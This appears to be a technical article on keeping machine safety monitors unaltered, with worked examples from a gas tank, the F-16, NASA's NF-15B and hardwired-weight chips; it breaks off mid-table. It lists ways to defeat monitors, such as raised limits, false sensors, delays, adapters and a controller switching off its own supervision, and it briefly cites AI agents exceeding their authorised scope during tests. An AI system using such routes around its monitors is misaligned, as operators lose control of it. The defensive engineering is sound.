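# Protecting an installed safety-monitor network from retraining, modification and tampering

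## What a safety monitor is and what can change it

A safety monitor is a component that checks the actions a machine's controller proposes and blocks, limits or replaces those that would be dangerous. The controller may be a neural network, a conventional program or a human operator. Engineers have built monitors for aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robot arms under many different names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists safety kernels, checkers, guardian agents, safety bags and emergency layers, among others.

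A monitor is useful only while it matches the version that somebody tested and approved. Its code and limits are usually stored in memory as data, as are its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes) if it is a neural network. A learning process, a fault, a maintenance error or an attack can change that data.

Such monitors are based on runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's output while the machine runs because nobody has been able to verify the controller fully beforehand. The controller can be a person, as in the example that opens *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision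 Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor on the jets since the autumn of 2014, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main attraction of this design is that it does not depend on the controller. Designers can concentrate on a monitor and a simple backup, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers need not repeat the safety verification each time the controller changes. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its complex controller runs beside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope. The drawback is that safety depends on a small part of the system, which Jackson and colleagues call the trusted base. They add that designers must also show that nothing outside the base can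 interfere with it.

### The switching rule

Write *x* for the state of the plant (the machine or process under control), *u* for the action the controller proposes, and *u_b* for the backup action, a simple safe action that stands ready. The monitor computes a risk score *m(x, u)*, and the designer fixes a limit *τ*. The rule is then:

> apply *u* if *m(x, u)* ≤ *τ*; otherwise apply *u_b*.

Notation varies. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses a safety margin instead of a risk score, so the inequality is reversed, but the logic is the same.

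In one example, a controller fills a tank with gas through a feed valve. The monitor is a neural network that receives the pressure reading and the proposed valve setting and predicts the highest pressure the tank will reach in the next ten seconds. The limit is 8 bar. The tank is safe up to 8.4 bar, and the margin allows for the time the valves take to move. When the tank is at 7.2 bar, the controller proposes to open the feed further, and the network predicts 8.6 bar. This is above the limit, so the monitor discards the proposal, and the backup action shuts the feed and opens a vent.

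The score has to be about the future, because 7.2 bar is harmless in itself. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no constraint at present from the smaller set of states in which the machine can also avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and approaching it at 100 miles per hour is only in the first set. If a vehicle can brake at one unit of acceleration and is approaching a wall at speed *v* from distance *d*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so the safe states are those with *v*² ≤ 2*d*. A monitor for that vehicle can calculate the score *v*² − 2*d* and compare it with a limit of zero, without using a network.

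The backup action has to work from whatever state the controller leaves the system in, but it can be much simpler than the controller. On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5g.

### Monitors that are neural networks

A formula is enough for a car and a wall, but real roads make it tempting to put a neural network in the monitor. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, tolerant (it intervenes only when it must) and sensitive (it catches danger across the usual range of conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three at once on a real road. A rule that brakes when 10% of the laser returns come from close range will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view, while a rule with a lower threshold will brake for snowflakes. Telling snow from motorcycles takes sophisticated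 perception, which generally means neural networks when cameras are involved.

Their own solution is to keep the monitor simple and make the controller supply the evidence, as readings that each sensor has signed. Others accept a neural network as the monitor. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes using a learned value function, which is in effect a network that estimates whether the fallback can still keep the system safe.

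*Detection of hazardous driving using machine learning* (Shirvani, Bramley and colleagues, 2021), an NVIDIA patent, describes a self-driving car that follows this pattern. One network, PlanningNet, learns to drive. A second, SafetyNet, learns to recognise hazardous driving from simulated hazards and from the behaviour of a third network designed to drive recklessly. SafetyNet receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the road and weather conditions, the planned path and the upcoming steering, throttle and brake commands, and it returns a hazard level between 0 and 1. Hand-coded safety rules can monitor PlanningNet at the same time. An arbiter selects what reaches the steering and brakes. In the patent's example, the arbiter consists of the simplest and most dependable hardware and software available.

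In one variant of the switching rule, a high hazard level first triggers PlanningNet to generate a new plan while the arbiter holds the existing commands. If no acceptable plan arrives within about 100 milliseconds, or three camera frames, the arbiter switches to a backup system or to manual control.

The patent describes options and is not evidence that any car on the road works this way. The inventors estimate that if each network misses 0.1% of hazardous situations, the pair will miss 0.0001%. That holds only if the two networks fail independently, but the patent allows both to rely on the same object detection. In that case, a pedestrian the detector misses would be absent from both networks' inputs.

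Two of the options affect how well the monitor is protected. The inventors suggest that designers could merge several networks into one with shared weights to save computing. Retraining the planner would then alter the monitor too. They also give PlanningNet an "intention flag", which it raises before a manoeuvre that would look abnormal, such as a swerve around an obstacle. While the flag is up, SafetyNet applies a relaxed standard or, in one version, produces no output. The flag is useful because a monitor that forbids all violent steering will sometimes cause a crash, but it also lets PlanningNet relax or turn off its own supervision.

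### Five ways to defeat the tank's monitor

In each case below the true pressure is 7.2 bar and the controller makes the same dangerous proposal.

| Case | Sensor reading | Predicted peak | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact monitor | 7.2 bar | 8.6 bar | 8 bar | Backup action |
| Altered weights | 7.2 bar | 7.6 bar | 8 bar | Proposal goes through |
| Raised limit | 7.2 bar | 8.6 bar | 9 bar | Proposal goes through |
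| False sensor value | 6.2 bar | 7.6 bar | 8 bar | Proposal goes through |
| Late check | 7.2 bar | 8.6 bar, but after the peak | 8 bar | Backup action starts too late |
| Bypassed switch | 7.2 bar | 8.6 bar | 8 bar | Valves obey the controller anyway |

Of the changes listed in the table, locking the weights prevents only changes to the weights. Raising the limit is easier than altering the weights because it means changing one number, while a network may have thousands, and the person making the change can predict exactly what it will do. Legitimate operators also want adjustable limits. For example, Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

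False sensor values are harder to deal with because the monitor runs correctly but on wrong data. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, observes that the usual safety guarantees assume either that the monitor has the true state or that its errors are random with a known rate. Neither assumption holds when an attacker chooses the errors. Suppose the tank has two gauges, one of which may be false, and they read 7.2 and 6.2 bar. The monitor cannot tell from the readings which gauge is right. With three gauges, the two correct ones agree, so the monitor can identify the false one.

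Al-Eryani proves the general version for noise-free measurements. If an attacker may control *q* measurement channels, the monitor can keep its guarantee only if the safety-relevant part of the state can still be determined after any 2*q* channels are removed. If that condition fails, the monitor can still act on the worst case that fits the readings, which for the two-gauge tank means using the higher reading. This keeps the tank safe but lets anyone who controls a gauge shut the plant down.

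A delay can defeat a monitor without any false data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), switching is safe only if there is enough lead time to cover the delays in sensing and switching. Monitors are often designed to act with little time to spare because early interventions annoy people. The Auto GCAS designers counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. On the tank, a controller can defeat the monitor by tying up a shared processor for ten seconds. This is one argument for a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual ones.

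Finally, a command may reach the valve by a path that avoids the switch, or somebody may turn the monitor off. Auto GCAS has an off switch, as its requirements demand. They also forbid automatic recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling, and whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions are sensible, but a false signal that one of them applies would stop the monitor from acting.

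### Where the changes come from

The same alteration can have different causes, and a defence against one cause may be useless against another. For example, the tank's limit of 8 bar is 1000 in binary, and flipping the last bit makes it 1001, which is 9 bar. A failing memory cell, a technician or a saboteur could flip that bit.

**Online learning** changes weights during operation and, unlike the other causes, does so intentionally. If a tank network keeps learning from daily readings and the pressure never passes 7 bar for months, the network could drift towards predicting low pressures whatever the valve does. Freezing the weights prevents this, but it also stops the network from improving with new data, which can be useful. Shirvani and colleagues, for example, want to use recordings of accidents from cars in service to improve SafetyNet's training.

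**Random hardware faults** can affect a network's data or the instructions that run it. Shirvani and colleagues note that deep networks generally tolerate isolated errors in the data but not faults in the instructions. Hobbs and colleagues describe some simple defences, such as raising an alarm when a component's regular "heartbeat" signal stops, or rejecting inputs outside a plausible range. To show why inputs matter, they give the example of a failed navigation unit, which must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

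**Mistaken maintenance** is an error by someone authorized to change the monitor, so a permissions check won't catch it. Ferreira and colleagues count bad model maintenance among the threats to machine-learning systems. For example, a technician might load last year's weights, or raise the tank's limit to 9 bar for a test and forget to restore it.

**Insiders and outside attackers**, unlike faults, adapt to a check by looking for a change that passes it. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues) cites the Stuxnet worm as evidence that some parties have both the motive and the resources to attack control systems. An insider may need fewer resources because they already have a password.

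**The controller itself** is the least familiar source. It can do harm without any intent to. If it shares memory with the monitor, an ordinary programming error can overwrite the limit. A controller that learns may also discover proposals that the monitor scores wrongly, because those proposals go through and earn a reward. Some AI systems can now get around technical barriers. The developers' own incident reports, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describe AI agents that acted outside their authorised scope during testing.

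### Memory locks, checksums and signatures

Engineers have a few tools for keeping stored data unchanged or detecting changes. The simplest is read-only memory, which the processor can read but cannot overwrite in normal operation. In the strict form, the manufacturer fixes the contents in the chip. Many devices instead use rewritable memory with a write lock, which protects the data only as well as access to the lock is controlled. An attacker cannot alter true read-only memory through software, but someone with physical access can replace the chip, and someone who controls the rest of the software may be able to make the processor read its limit from elsewhere. Building a network's weights into the circuit itself takes the same approach further.

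The remaining tools detect changes but do not prevent them. A checksum is a short number that a device computes from the data by simple, public arithmetic. If the tank's settings are the bytes 8, 12 and 5, their sum is 25. A fault that turns the 8 into a 9 makes the sum 26, which no longer matches the stored reference. An attacker who makes the same change can easily hide it by lowering the 12 to 11, which brings the sum back to 25, or by storing 26 as the new reference.

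A cryptographic hash is a much stronger fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given one, so the trick with the 12 no longer works. But the algorithm is public, so an attacker who can overwrite both the settings and the stored hash can still compute a new hash to match the changed settings. The reference copy of the hash must therefore be stored where the attacker cannot write, for instance in read-only memory.

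A keyed code, usually called a message authentication code, is calculated from the data and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data, even with write access to everything else. But the device needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts the key from one tank controller can forge codes for every other controller that shares it.

A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer signs the approved version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a public key that cannot make signatures. Someone who takes the device apart therefore finds nothing they can use to forge a signature, which is why vendors commonly sign software updates. To get an altered version accepted, an attacker must steal the private key, persuade its holder to sign the altered version, or replace the public key in the device. An easier attack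 is to reinstall an old version with a known fault, because its signature is still valid and the device will accept it unless it also checks version numbers.

All of this concerns whether data has changed or who approved it. As Al-Eryani stresses, authenticating a channel does not make its content true. If somebody closes the valve between a tank and its gauge, the gauge will keep sending validly signed readings, but they will show the pressure of the gas trapped in its own pipe.

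### Blocking bad changes and delaying good ones

Suppose that after a year the tank's engineers find that their network predicts half a bar too low whenever the gas arrives cold. Nothing in the network has changed, and every measure that kept it unchanged now obstructs the repair. If the weights are in read-only memory, the engineers need a new chip and a shutdown to fit it, and if the weights are signed, they need the holder of the private key to sign the corrected ones. Until the repair is made, the owners must either stop the plant or run it under a monitor they know is faulty.

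Retesting a corrected monitor may add more to the wait than the lock does, because the corrected monitor is a new one. Jackson and colleagues mention that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code, took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. Testing instead of proving can also take a long time. They cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. A change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered so far. A small network on a tank is much easier to verify, but it would still have to be verified again after a correction.

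Whether a slow correction is the cautious choice depends on which way the monitor errs. Operators switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single false recovery, with no ground collision in prospect, would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off. A lock that delays the correction of an oversensitive monitor for months protects the weights but encourages operators to bypass the switch. One remedy is a quick route for urgent corrections, with fewer signatures and less testing, but an attacker or a careless technician can use that route too.

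## A shutdown network built into hardware

A monitor whose weights are part of its circuitry should be the hardest kind to rewrite. Spiker (1996), in *Safe system provided with neural circuit*, describes an early step in that direction, an emergency shutdown system for petrochemical works and other process plants. A neural network implemented in hardware performs the safety function, and the installed system contains no software. GTI Industrial Automation, a Dutch company, owned the patent on the design (US 5,586,220). The patent doesn't establish that the system was ever built or that it worked, and Spiker gives no test results.

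The system does less than the tank monitor in the earlier example. It receives only the plant's readings, not the controller's proposed actions, and it acts when a reading passes a limit.

### One circuit to shut down, another to warn

Engineers store limits in the shutdown circuit beforehand. If a reading passes one of them, the circuit shuts down the whole process without waiting for an operator, and it always completes the shutdown.

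The warning circuit is a separate neural network with limits on how readings may change over time. Suppose the tank's shutdown limit is 8 bar and the pressure is rising from 6 bar by 0.2 bar a minute. The shutdown circuit does nothing for ten minutes. The warning circuit can recognise the trend early and alert the operator or the control system, which may then correct it and avoid a costly shutdown. If neither does, the shutdown circuit acts at 8 bar.

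According to Spiker, the two circuits work completely independently and cannot influence each other. However, digital signals reach both networks through the same filter and converter, so a fault in either component could corrupt the input to both networks.

The design also shuts the plant down if power is lost, a principle known as "de-energize to trip". The output amplifiers must supply electricity to keep the plant's valves open. If a component fails, the system falls to logic zero, the amplifiers stop supplying power and the valves close. A reading that passes its limit also produces a zero, so a cut wire has the same effect as a dangerous pressure. A saboteur who smashes the monitor therefore stops production rather than leaving the plant running unprotected. The principle does not help if the network has the wrong weights and keeps sending a "one" as if the plant were safe.

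### Where the limits are

Spiker distributes the limits over the network's neurons, so that many weights together, rather than a single memory cell, determine when the output changes. He suggests that the neurons' functions might overlap by as much as 99%, so that the failure of any one would not matter, and he isolates the neurons electrically to stop faults from spreading. An attacker could not raise such a limit by changing one number. The drawback is that an inspector could not read the limit directly and would have to find it by feeding in test signals and watching the output.

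For analogue readings such as pressure, though, the threshold is outside the network. A trip amplifier compares the reading with this threshold and passes only a one or a zero to the shutdown circuit. Staff can adjust the threshold on site or remotely, so the easiest attack on the tank's monitor, raising the limit, is possible again.

Spiker fixes the maximum threshold in the wiring. If the hardwired maximum on the tank is 8 bar, an operator can lower the setting to 7 bar for a delicate operation and raise it again afterwards, but nobody can remotely set it above 8 bar. Someone with access to the setting could still lower it far enough to shut the plant down. The maximum also stays the same as the plant ages. If corrosion leaves the tank safe only up to 7.5 bar, a maximum of 8 bar is too high.

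### Training from a table of causes and effects

External equipment trains the network. A microprocessor controls two simulators, one that feeds signals to the system's inputs and one that imposes the desired signals on its outputs. The engineers take the pairs of input and output signals from a cause-and-effect diagram, which lists the output that should follow from each set of inputs. As the equipment repeats the pairs, the network adjusts its weights until it produces the right outputs by itself.

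Because the trip amplifiers reduce analogue readings to ones and zeros, engineers could test a small shutdown network on every possible input. Three binary inputs have eight combinations, and twenty have about a million, which would take 17 minutes to test at a thousand tests a second. Forty inputs would take about 35 years at the same rate. A complete test shows only that the network matches the table, so it would not catch a mistake in the table itself.

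A network implemented in hardware can still be changed. Its weights must be adjustable during training, and Spiker describes no lock that prevents changes afterwards. Unless the builder added one, such as the key switch found on many shutdown controllers, someone could presumably retrain the network by reconnecting the training equipment with a different table.

Spiker also allows the sensor-checking networks to learn while the plant is running. These networks compare each analogue signal with its own history or with a second transmitter and raise an alarm if it deviates. They can learn from the external equipment or train themselves over a preselected period of normal operation. Self-training is convenient because every sensor behaves a little differently, but if a gauge reads half a bar low throughout that period, the network will learn the error as normal.

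Some plant safety sensors have since come to use neural networks. A 2016 article in the trade magazine Control Global recommended gas and flame detectors that use them, as one layer of protection among several. This is some evidence that the industry accepts neural networks in a safety role, but not that anyone has fixed the networks' weights in hardware.

### Three ways to make weights permanent

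A designer who wants the weights to be permanent has three main options.

**Mask ROM** is read-only memory in the strict sense, with its data fixed at the factory. The factory prints a chip in layers, using a patterned plate called a mask for each, and the pattern of one or two layers can hold the data. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) presents open-source software that turns a network's weights into such a pattern. Each weight is +1, −1 or 0 and has its own transistor, which the pattern connects to one wire for +1, to another for −1 and to neither for 0. The rest of the chip is the same whatever the weights are. The test array holds 2,048 weights, which might be enough for a small monitor like the tank's, but Pai does not expect finished chips until 2027.

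**One-time-programmable memory** leaves the factory blank. The monitor's manufacturer writes the data by permanently changing tiny fuses or similar elements. Blank elements may remain writable unless the chip has a lock. If a blank element counts as 0, someone could still change the tank's limit from 1000 (8 bar) to 1001 (9 bar). A simple defence is to store the opposite pattern, 0111, beside it. To match a limit of 9, that copy would have to become 0110, but the memory cannot turn a 1 back into a 0.

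**Weights built into logic** are part of the circuit itself, not stored in memory. Design software turns each weight into a circuit that can multiply only by that weight. The weights are fixed once the design is complete, before the factory makes any masks.

| Method | When the weights become fixed | Who could still change them | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | When the factory makes the chip | Before that, anyone who can edit the mask files; later, anyone who can swap the chip | New masks for one or more layers, a production run and a visit to the plant |
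| One-time-programmable memory | When the manufacturer writes each chip | The person writing it; later, anyone who can write blank elements or swap the chip | A blank chip, a short programming job and a visit to the plant |
| Weights built into logic | When the design is complete | Before manufacture, anyone who can edit the design; later, anyone who can swap the chip | A new circuit layout, possibly a full set of masks, a production run and a visit to the plant |

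In all three cases, a well-equipped laboratory could also cut or join wires on an individual chip, but swapping the chip would usually be easier.

For a small monitor, one-time-programmable memory looks like the best compromise, because engineers can make corrections without ordering a new design from a factory. For large networks, efficiency is a different reason to build the weights into the hardware. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that, in a design for superconducting circuits, programmable weights need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as hardwired ones, not counting the memory to store them.

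Replacing fixed weights can be extremely expensive for a large language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, estimate the cost of hardwiring a model with 120 billion weights into 16 chips, using an advanced 5-nanometre process. A straightforward design would need over $6 billion worth of masks. Putting the weights only in the upper layers of wiring lets the chips share most of their masks, which reduces the estimated development cost to $184 million and the cost of a later change of weights to $44.3 million. The team has not built the chips. A tank monitor could use a much older and cheaper process, but having fewer weights would not in itself make its masks cheaper.

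### A commercial chip with fixed weights

The Canadian company Taalas launched a chip of this kind, the HC1, in February 2026. It stores Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, in mask ROM. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the chip measures 815 square millimetres, has 53 billion transistors and uses about 200 watts per card. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, reports that in Taalas's own test the chip generated 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the best alternative. Bajic also acknowledges that compressing the weights to three and six bits made the model's answers somewhat worse.

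Changing the model means changing two metal layers of the chip, which Taalas says takes about two months from receiving the weights. The company's vice president of products told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as putting it on a custom chip. For a small safety monitor, which is cheap to train, the more expensive step would probably be making the chip.

Parts of the HC1 remain adjustable. Users can change the length of text that the model takes into account, and they can add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights held in ordinary writable memory. If a layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a fixed table of weights *W*, an adapter changes the result to

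> *Wx* + *BAx*,

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller tables. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* has nearly 17 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 (*A* has eight rows and *B* eight columns) has only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

Adapters are a sensible way to customise a chatbot that cannot otherwise change, but in a safety monitor they would largely defeat the purpose of fixing the weights. On the tank, an adapter could have the same effect as altered weights while every weight in the ROM stayed correct. A monitor on such a chip would need its adapters removed or locked as well.

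Taalas released the HC1 as a chatbot demonstration and an online service, and Bajic mentions no safety use. AMD has since bought the company and plans to use the technology alongside its own AI processors, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). The HC1 is good evidence that a factory can fix billions of weights in silicon, but it has no track record as a safety monitor.

### False inputs, swapped chips and built-in errors

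Online learning, malicious software and memory errors that flip stored bits cannot change weights built into the wiring. But the monitor still depends on its inputs. Pearson (1992) warned that technicians can change the range of a "smart" transmitter on site or from a control room, and that mistakes when changing it could lead to loss of control.

Suppose the tank's transmitter represents 0 to 10 bar as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. At 7.2 bar it sends 15.5 milliamps. If a technician changes the range to 0 to 12 bar without changing the monitor to match, the transmitter sends 13.6 milliamps at the same pressure, which the monitor reads as 6 bar. A hardwired limit of 8 bar would then trip only when the true pressure reached 9.6 bar, although the tank is safe only up to 8.4 bar.

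Fixing the weights does not stop anyone from replacing the chip, so the plant also needs locked cabinets, seals and records of which chip is installed. Engineers could test the installed chip against the cause-and-effect table, which would catch the wrong chip or a crude forgery. A more careful forger could build a chip that passes this test and misbehaves only after a particular sequence of inputs.

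Errors made before manufacture are the hardest to deal with, because locking the network into hardware preserves them too. While designing his chip, Pai found three accidental connections that the standard checks on the whole chip could not detect. One of them tied all 16 outputs of a sensing block to the power supply, which made the block useless. The faulty block got through one complete run of the design process because its warning looked like a known harmless one. Pai caught all three errors by comparing each part of the layout, transistor by transistor, with a circuit diagram generated from the same data.

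Errors can also enter when software converts the weights into a form that suits the chip. When Pai rounded a published model's original weights to +1, −1 or 0, only 98.5% of them matched the official rounded version, and he calls the result a near twin of the model. Engineers therefore have to test a safety monitor's converted weights, because approval of the original network does not cover them.

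If a factory then makes a thousand chips from the same masks, all of them will have the same error. Spiker's adjustable threshold can compensate for some errors. If the tank's network predicts half a bar too low, the operators can lower the threshold from 8 to 7.5 bar the same day and run the plant more cautiously until the new chip arrives. The hardwired maximum allows this because it only prevents them from setting the threshold dangerously high. If a monitor shuts the plant down too often, the operators cannot correct it this way, because they would need to raise the threshold above the maximum. They would have to put up with the false alarms or wait for new hardware.

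## Learning and limits on separate computers in NASA's NF-15B

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System let its network change its weights in flight, unlike a system with a network fixed in hardware. The engineers limited the network's commands and ran those limits on separate computers, where the network could not alter them. The network was part of the controller, and the safety monitor was fixed logic that contained no network.

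NASA used the NF-15B to test whether a learning network could help a pilot fly a damaged aircraft home. The plane was a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small extra wings) ahead of the main ones and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes flights in 2006 in which the team simulated damage by either freezing a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, or making the canards respond wrongly to the angle of the oncoming air. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that with one stabilator frozen, pulling the stick produces half the expected pitching force and a significant roll. The network had to correct for this without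 any information about what had failed.

An earlier version of the system used two networks. Phelan reported in Flight International that one was trained before the flight, and the other tracked how the aircraft's measured behaviour differed from the first network's predictions. In the 2006 version, the network learned directly from errors in the aircraft's response.

### One computer for learning, four for flying

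The NF-15B had four redundant flight control channels, so a fault in one would not bring the aircraft down. Each channel had three processors. Two ran the ordinary control laws and managed the redundancy, and the third ran the research control laws and the safety monitors.

The network ran on a single added computer, the Airborne Research Test System, with no second copy to compare it with. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk. The team therefore assumed that the network's output might go "hard over" at any moment, rapidly driving a control surface in one direction and holding it there. The monitor worked the same way whether the cause was bad learning, a programming error or a broken circuit.

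Because the computers were separate, a memory error or crash in the learning computer could not overwrite a limit in the flight computers or use up their processing time. (A hypervisor tries to provide the same separation on one shared computer.) The learning computer could affect the flying only through messages sent over a data bus, including its roll, pitch and yaw commands. The flight computers ran their monitors 80 times a second. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that every input to the monitors came from redundant sources except the network's commands and the sideslip angle.

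The separation also put more computing power on the less trusted side. The learning computer had 400-megahertz processors, while the flight computers used the much older Motorola 68040. This imbalance later ruled out one of the monitors the team wanted.

### The learning rule

The research controller worked out how the aircraft ought to respond to the stick, compared this with its actual motion and corrected the difference. The network added a further correction, *U_ad*, which was simply its inputs multiplied by its weights and added up. Larson and colleagues give the rule for changing the weights as

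> d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*Z B_a* + *L*|*Z*|*W*)

where:

- *W* is the set of weights, and d*W*/d*t* is the rate at which they change.
- *B_a*, the basis function, is the set of inputs after the network has combined them. They include sensor readings, control commands and a constant.
- *Z*, the learning signal, measures the error in the aircraft's response. It takes account of the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.
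- *G*, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning.
- *L*, the error-modification term, restrains the growth of the weights.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at zero with a constant input of 1, and *G* is 1, *L* is 0.5 and *Z* is −0.4. The weight first grows at 0.4 per second, or 0.005 in each step of 1/80 second. As it grows, the second term slows its growth more. The two terms would cancel at a weight of 2, so the weight will not pass 2 however long the error lasts. If the error disappears, both terms become zero and the weight stops changing.

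The team also added dead zones, which stopped the network from learning from small errors, and a maximum size for each weight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that the team set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The networks were tiny by present standards, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw.

Even so, it is doubtful that anyone proved the learning was stable. Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the weights and the error in following the reference model remain bounded. Such a proof finds a quantity, like the energy of a swinging pendulum, that cannot keep growing while the system runs. But that year Burken and Larson, two members of the same team, presented slides saying that the project's attempt to prove stability by Lyapunov methods for verification was "not conclusive". Perhaps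 the first statement refers to the general theory and the second to the actual aircraft. The second is safer to rely on because it concerns the evidence for letting the aircraft fly.

Even a successful proof would not have guaranteed safety, because a bounded error can still be large enough to break the airframe, and the proof would apply only if the computer executed the equations correctly. The conference version of *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* includes a test card showing that four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout two simulator tests with no failure present. They stayed much smaller than one and had little effect on the aircraft, but the engineers could not assume that the weights would always settle.

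The safety case therefore depended on limiting the network's authority, meaning how far and how fast it could move the aircraft, whatever it had learned. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, looks back at the NF-15B and argues that any safety function for such a controller must act between the controller and the actuators that move the control surfaces, which is where NASA put its monitor. Ladkin also argues that electrotechnical safety standards still do not deal adequately with adaptive controllers, so a designer today could not simply follow a standard instead.

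### Why fixed limits on the aircraft were too late

The pilot required that switching the network off never change vertical acceleration by more than 2 g or lateral acceleration by more than 0.5 g from trimmed flight (steady flight with the controls in balance). Level flight is at 1 g, so the vertical limit allowed a peak of 3 g. The team also wanted to keep structural loads below 80% of the design limit load, the greatest load the airframe was designed to meet in service.

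The first monitor compared the aircraft's state with fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration, roll rate and altitude, and returned the aircraft to conventional control when one of them passed its limit. In a simulation of a hard-over pitch command, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hard-over, the monitor did not act because the lateral acceleration did not reach its limit.

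In the first case, as in the gas tank example, the check came too late. By the time the acceleration was excessive, the aircraft was already moving too violently to stop in time. The engineers needed to catch the command before the aircraft responded to it. A low fixed limit on the command would have done that, but it would also have blocked the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs.

### The floating limiter

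Their solution was a limit that moves. The floating limiter places a window around each of the network's commands and works as follows:

1. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow.
2. The window moves to keep the command at its centre, but only up to a set speed, the drift rate.
3. If the command moves in one direction faster than the window can follow, it reaches the edge. The limiter then holds it at the edge, so it can go no further than the window drifts.
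4. The flight computer sends a signal that stops the network from learning, and a persistence counter starts. If the command moves back inside the window, the counter returns to zero.
5. If the command stays at the edge for the full persistence time, the flight computer disengages the network.
6. A fixed range limit lies outside the window. A command that reaches it triggers disengagement immediately.
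7. After any disengagement, control passes to the conventional laws over one second, which avoids a jolt.

When the limiter holds back a correction, the network no longer gets the response it commands, and the error persists. Without the signal to stop learning, the learning rule would keep increasing the weights to remove that error, and the network would return to normal operation with weights that were too large.

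Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the formula for the upper edge. If *s* is the network's command, Δ the distance from the command to the edge, *R* the drift rate and *h* the length of a time step, the new upper edge is the smaller of

> *s* + Δ and (previous upper edge) + *Rh*.

The lower edge works in the same way with the signs reversed.

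The following hypothetical sequence uses the team's pitch constants for the period just after a stabilator freezes at its current position. The network's pitch command is an angular acceleration, in units of degrees per second squared. The window extends 52 units to each side and can drift by 50 units a second, or 0.625 units per step at 80 Hz. The persistence time is 0.1 seconds, or eight steps, and the range limit on the limiter's output is 300 units. The network's command first jumps harmlessly to 40, then sticks at 200 when the network fails.

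| Time (seconds) | Network's command | Upper edge | Command passed on | Persistence count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0125 | 40 | 52.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 200 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 200 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 4 |
| 0.1125 | 200 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 8: disengage |
| 0.6125 | ignored | none | about 29, fading | none |
| 1.1125 | ignored | none | 0 | none |

The last two rows assume a linear fade. At most 57.6 units of the faulty 200-unit command reach the aircraft, and only briefly.

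The range limit catches commands that grow slowly. If a fault raised the command by 40 units every second, the window could keep up and the persistence counter would never start. The monitor would disengage the network only when the command reached 300, after seven and a half seconds. Until then, the aircraft would depend on the pilot, who had three ways to disengage the system by hand.

In simulation, the limiter dealt well with the sudden failures it was designed for. Larson and colleagues inserted hard-over commands into demanding manoeuvres at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. These are the results they report for two cases that began in level flight:

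| Simulated damage | Peak vertical acceleration without limiter | With limiter | Peak lateral acceleration without limiter | With limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard response reversed and halved | 11 g | about 2.5 g | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g |
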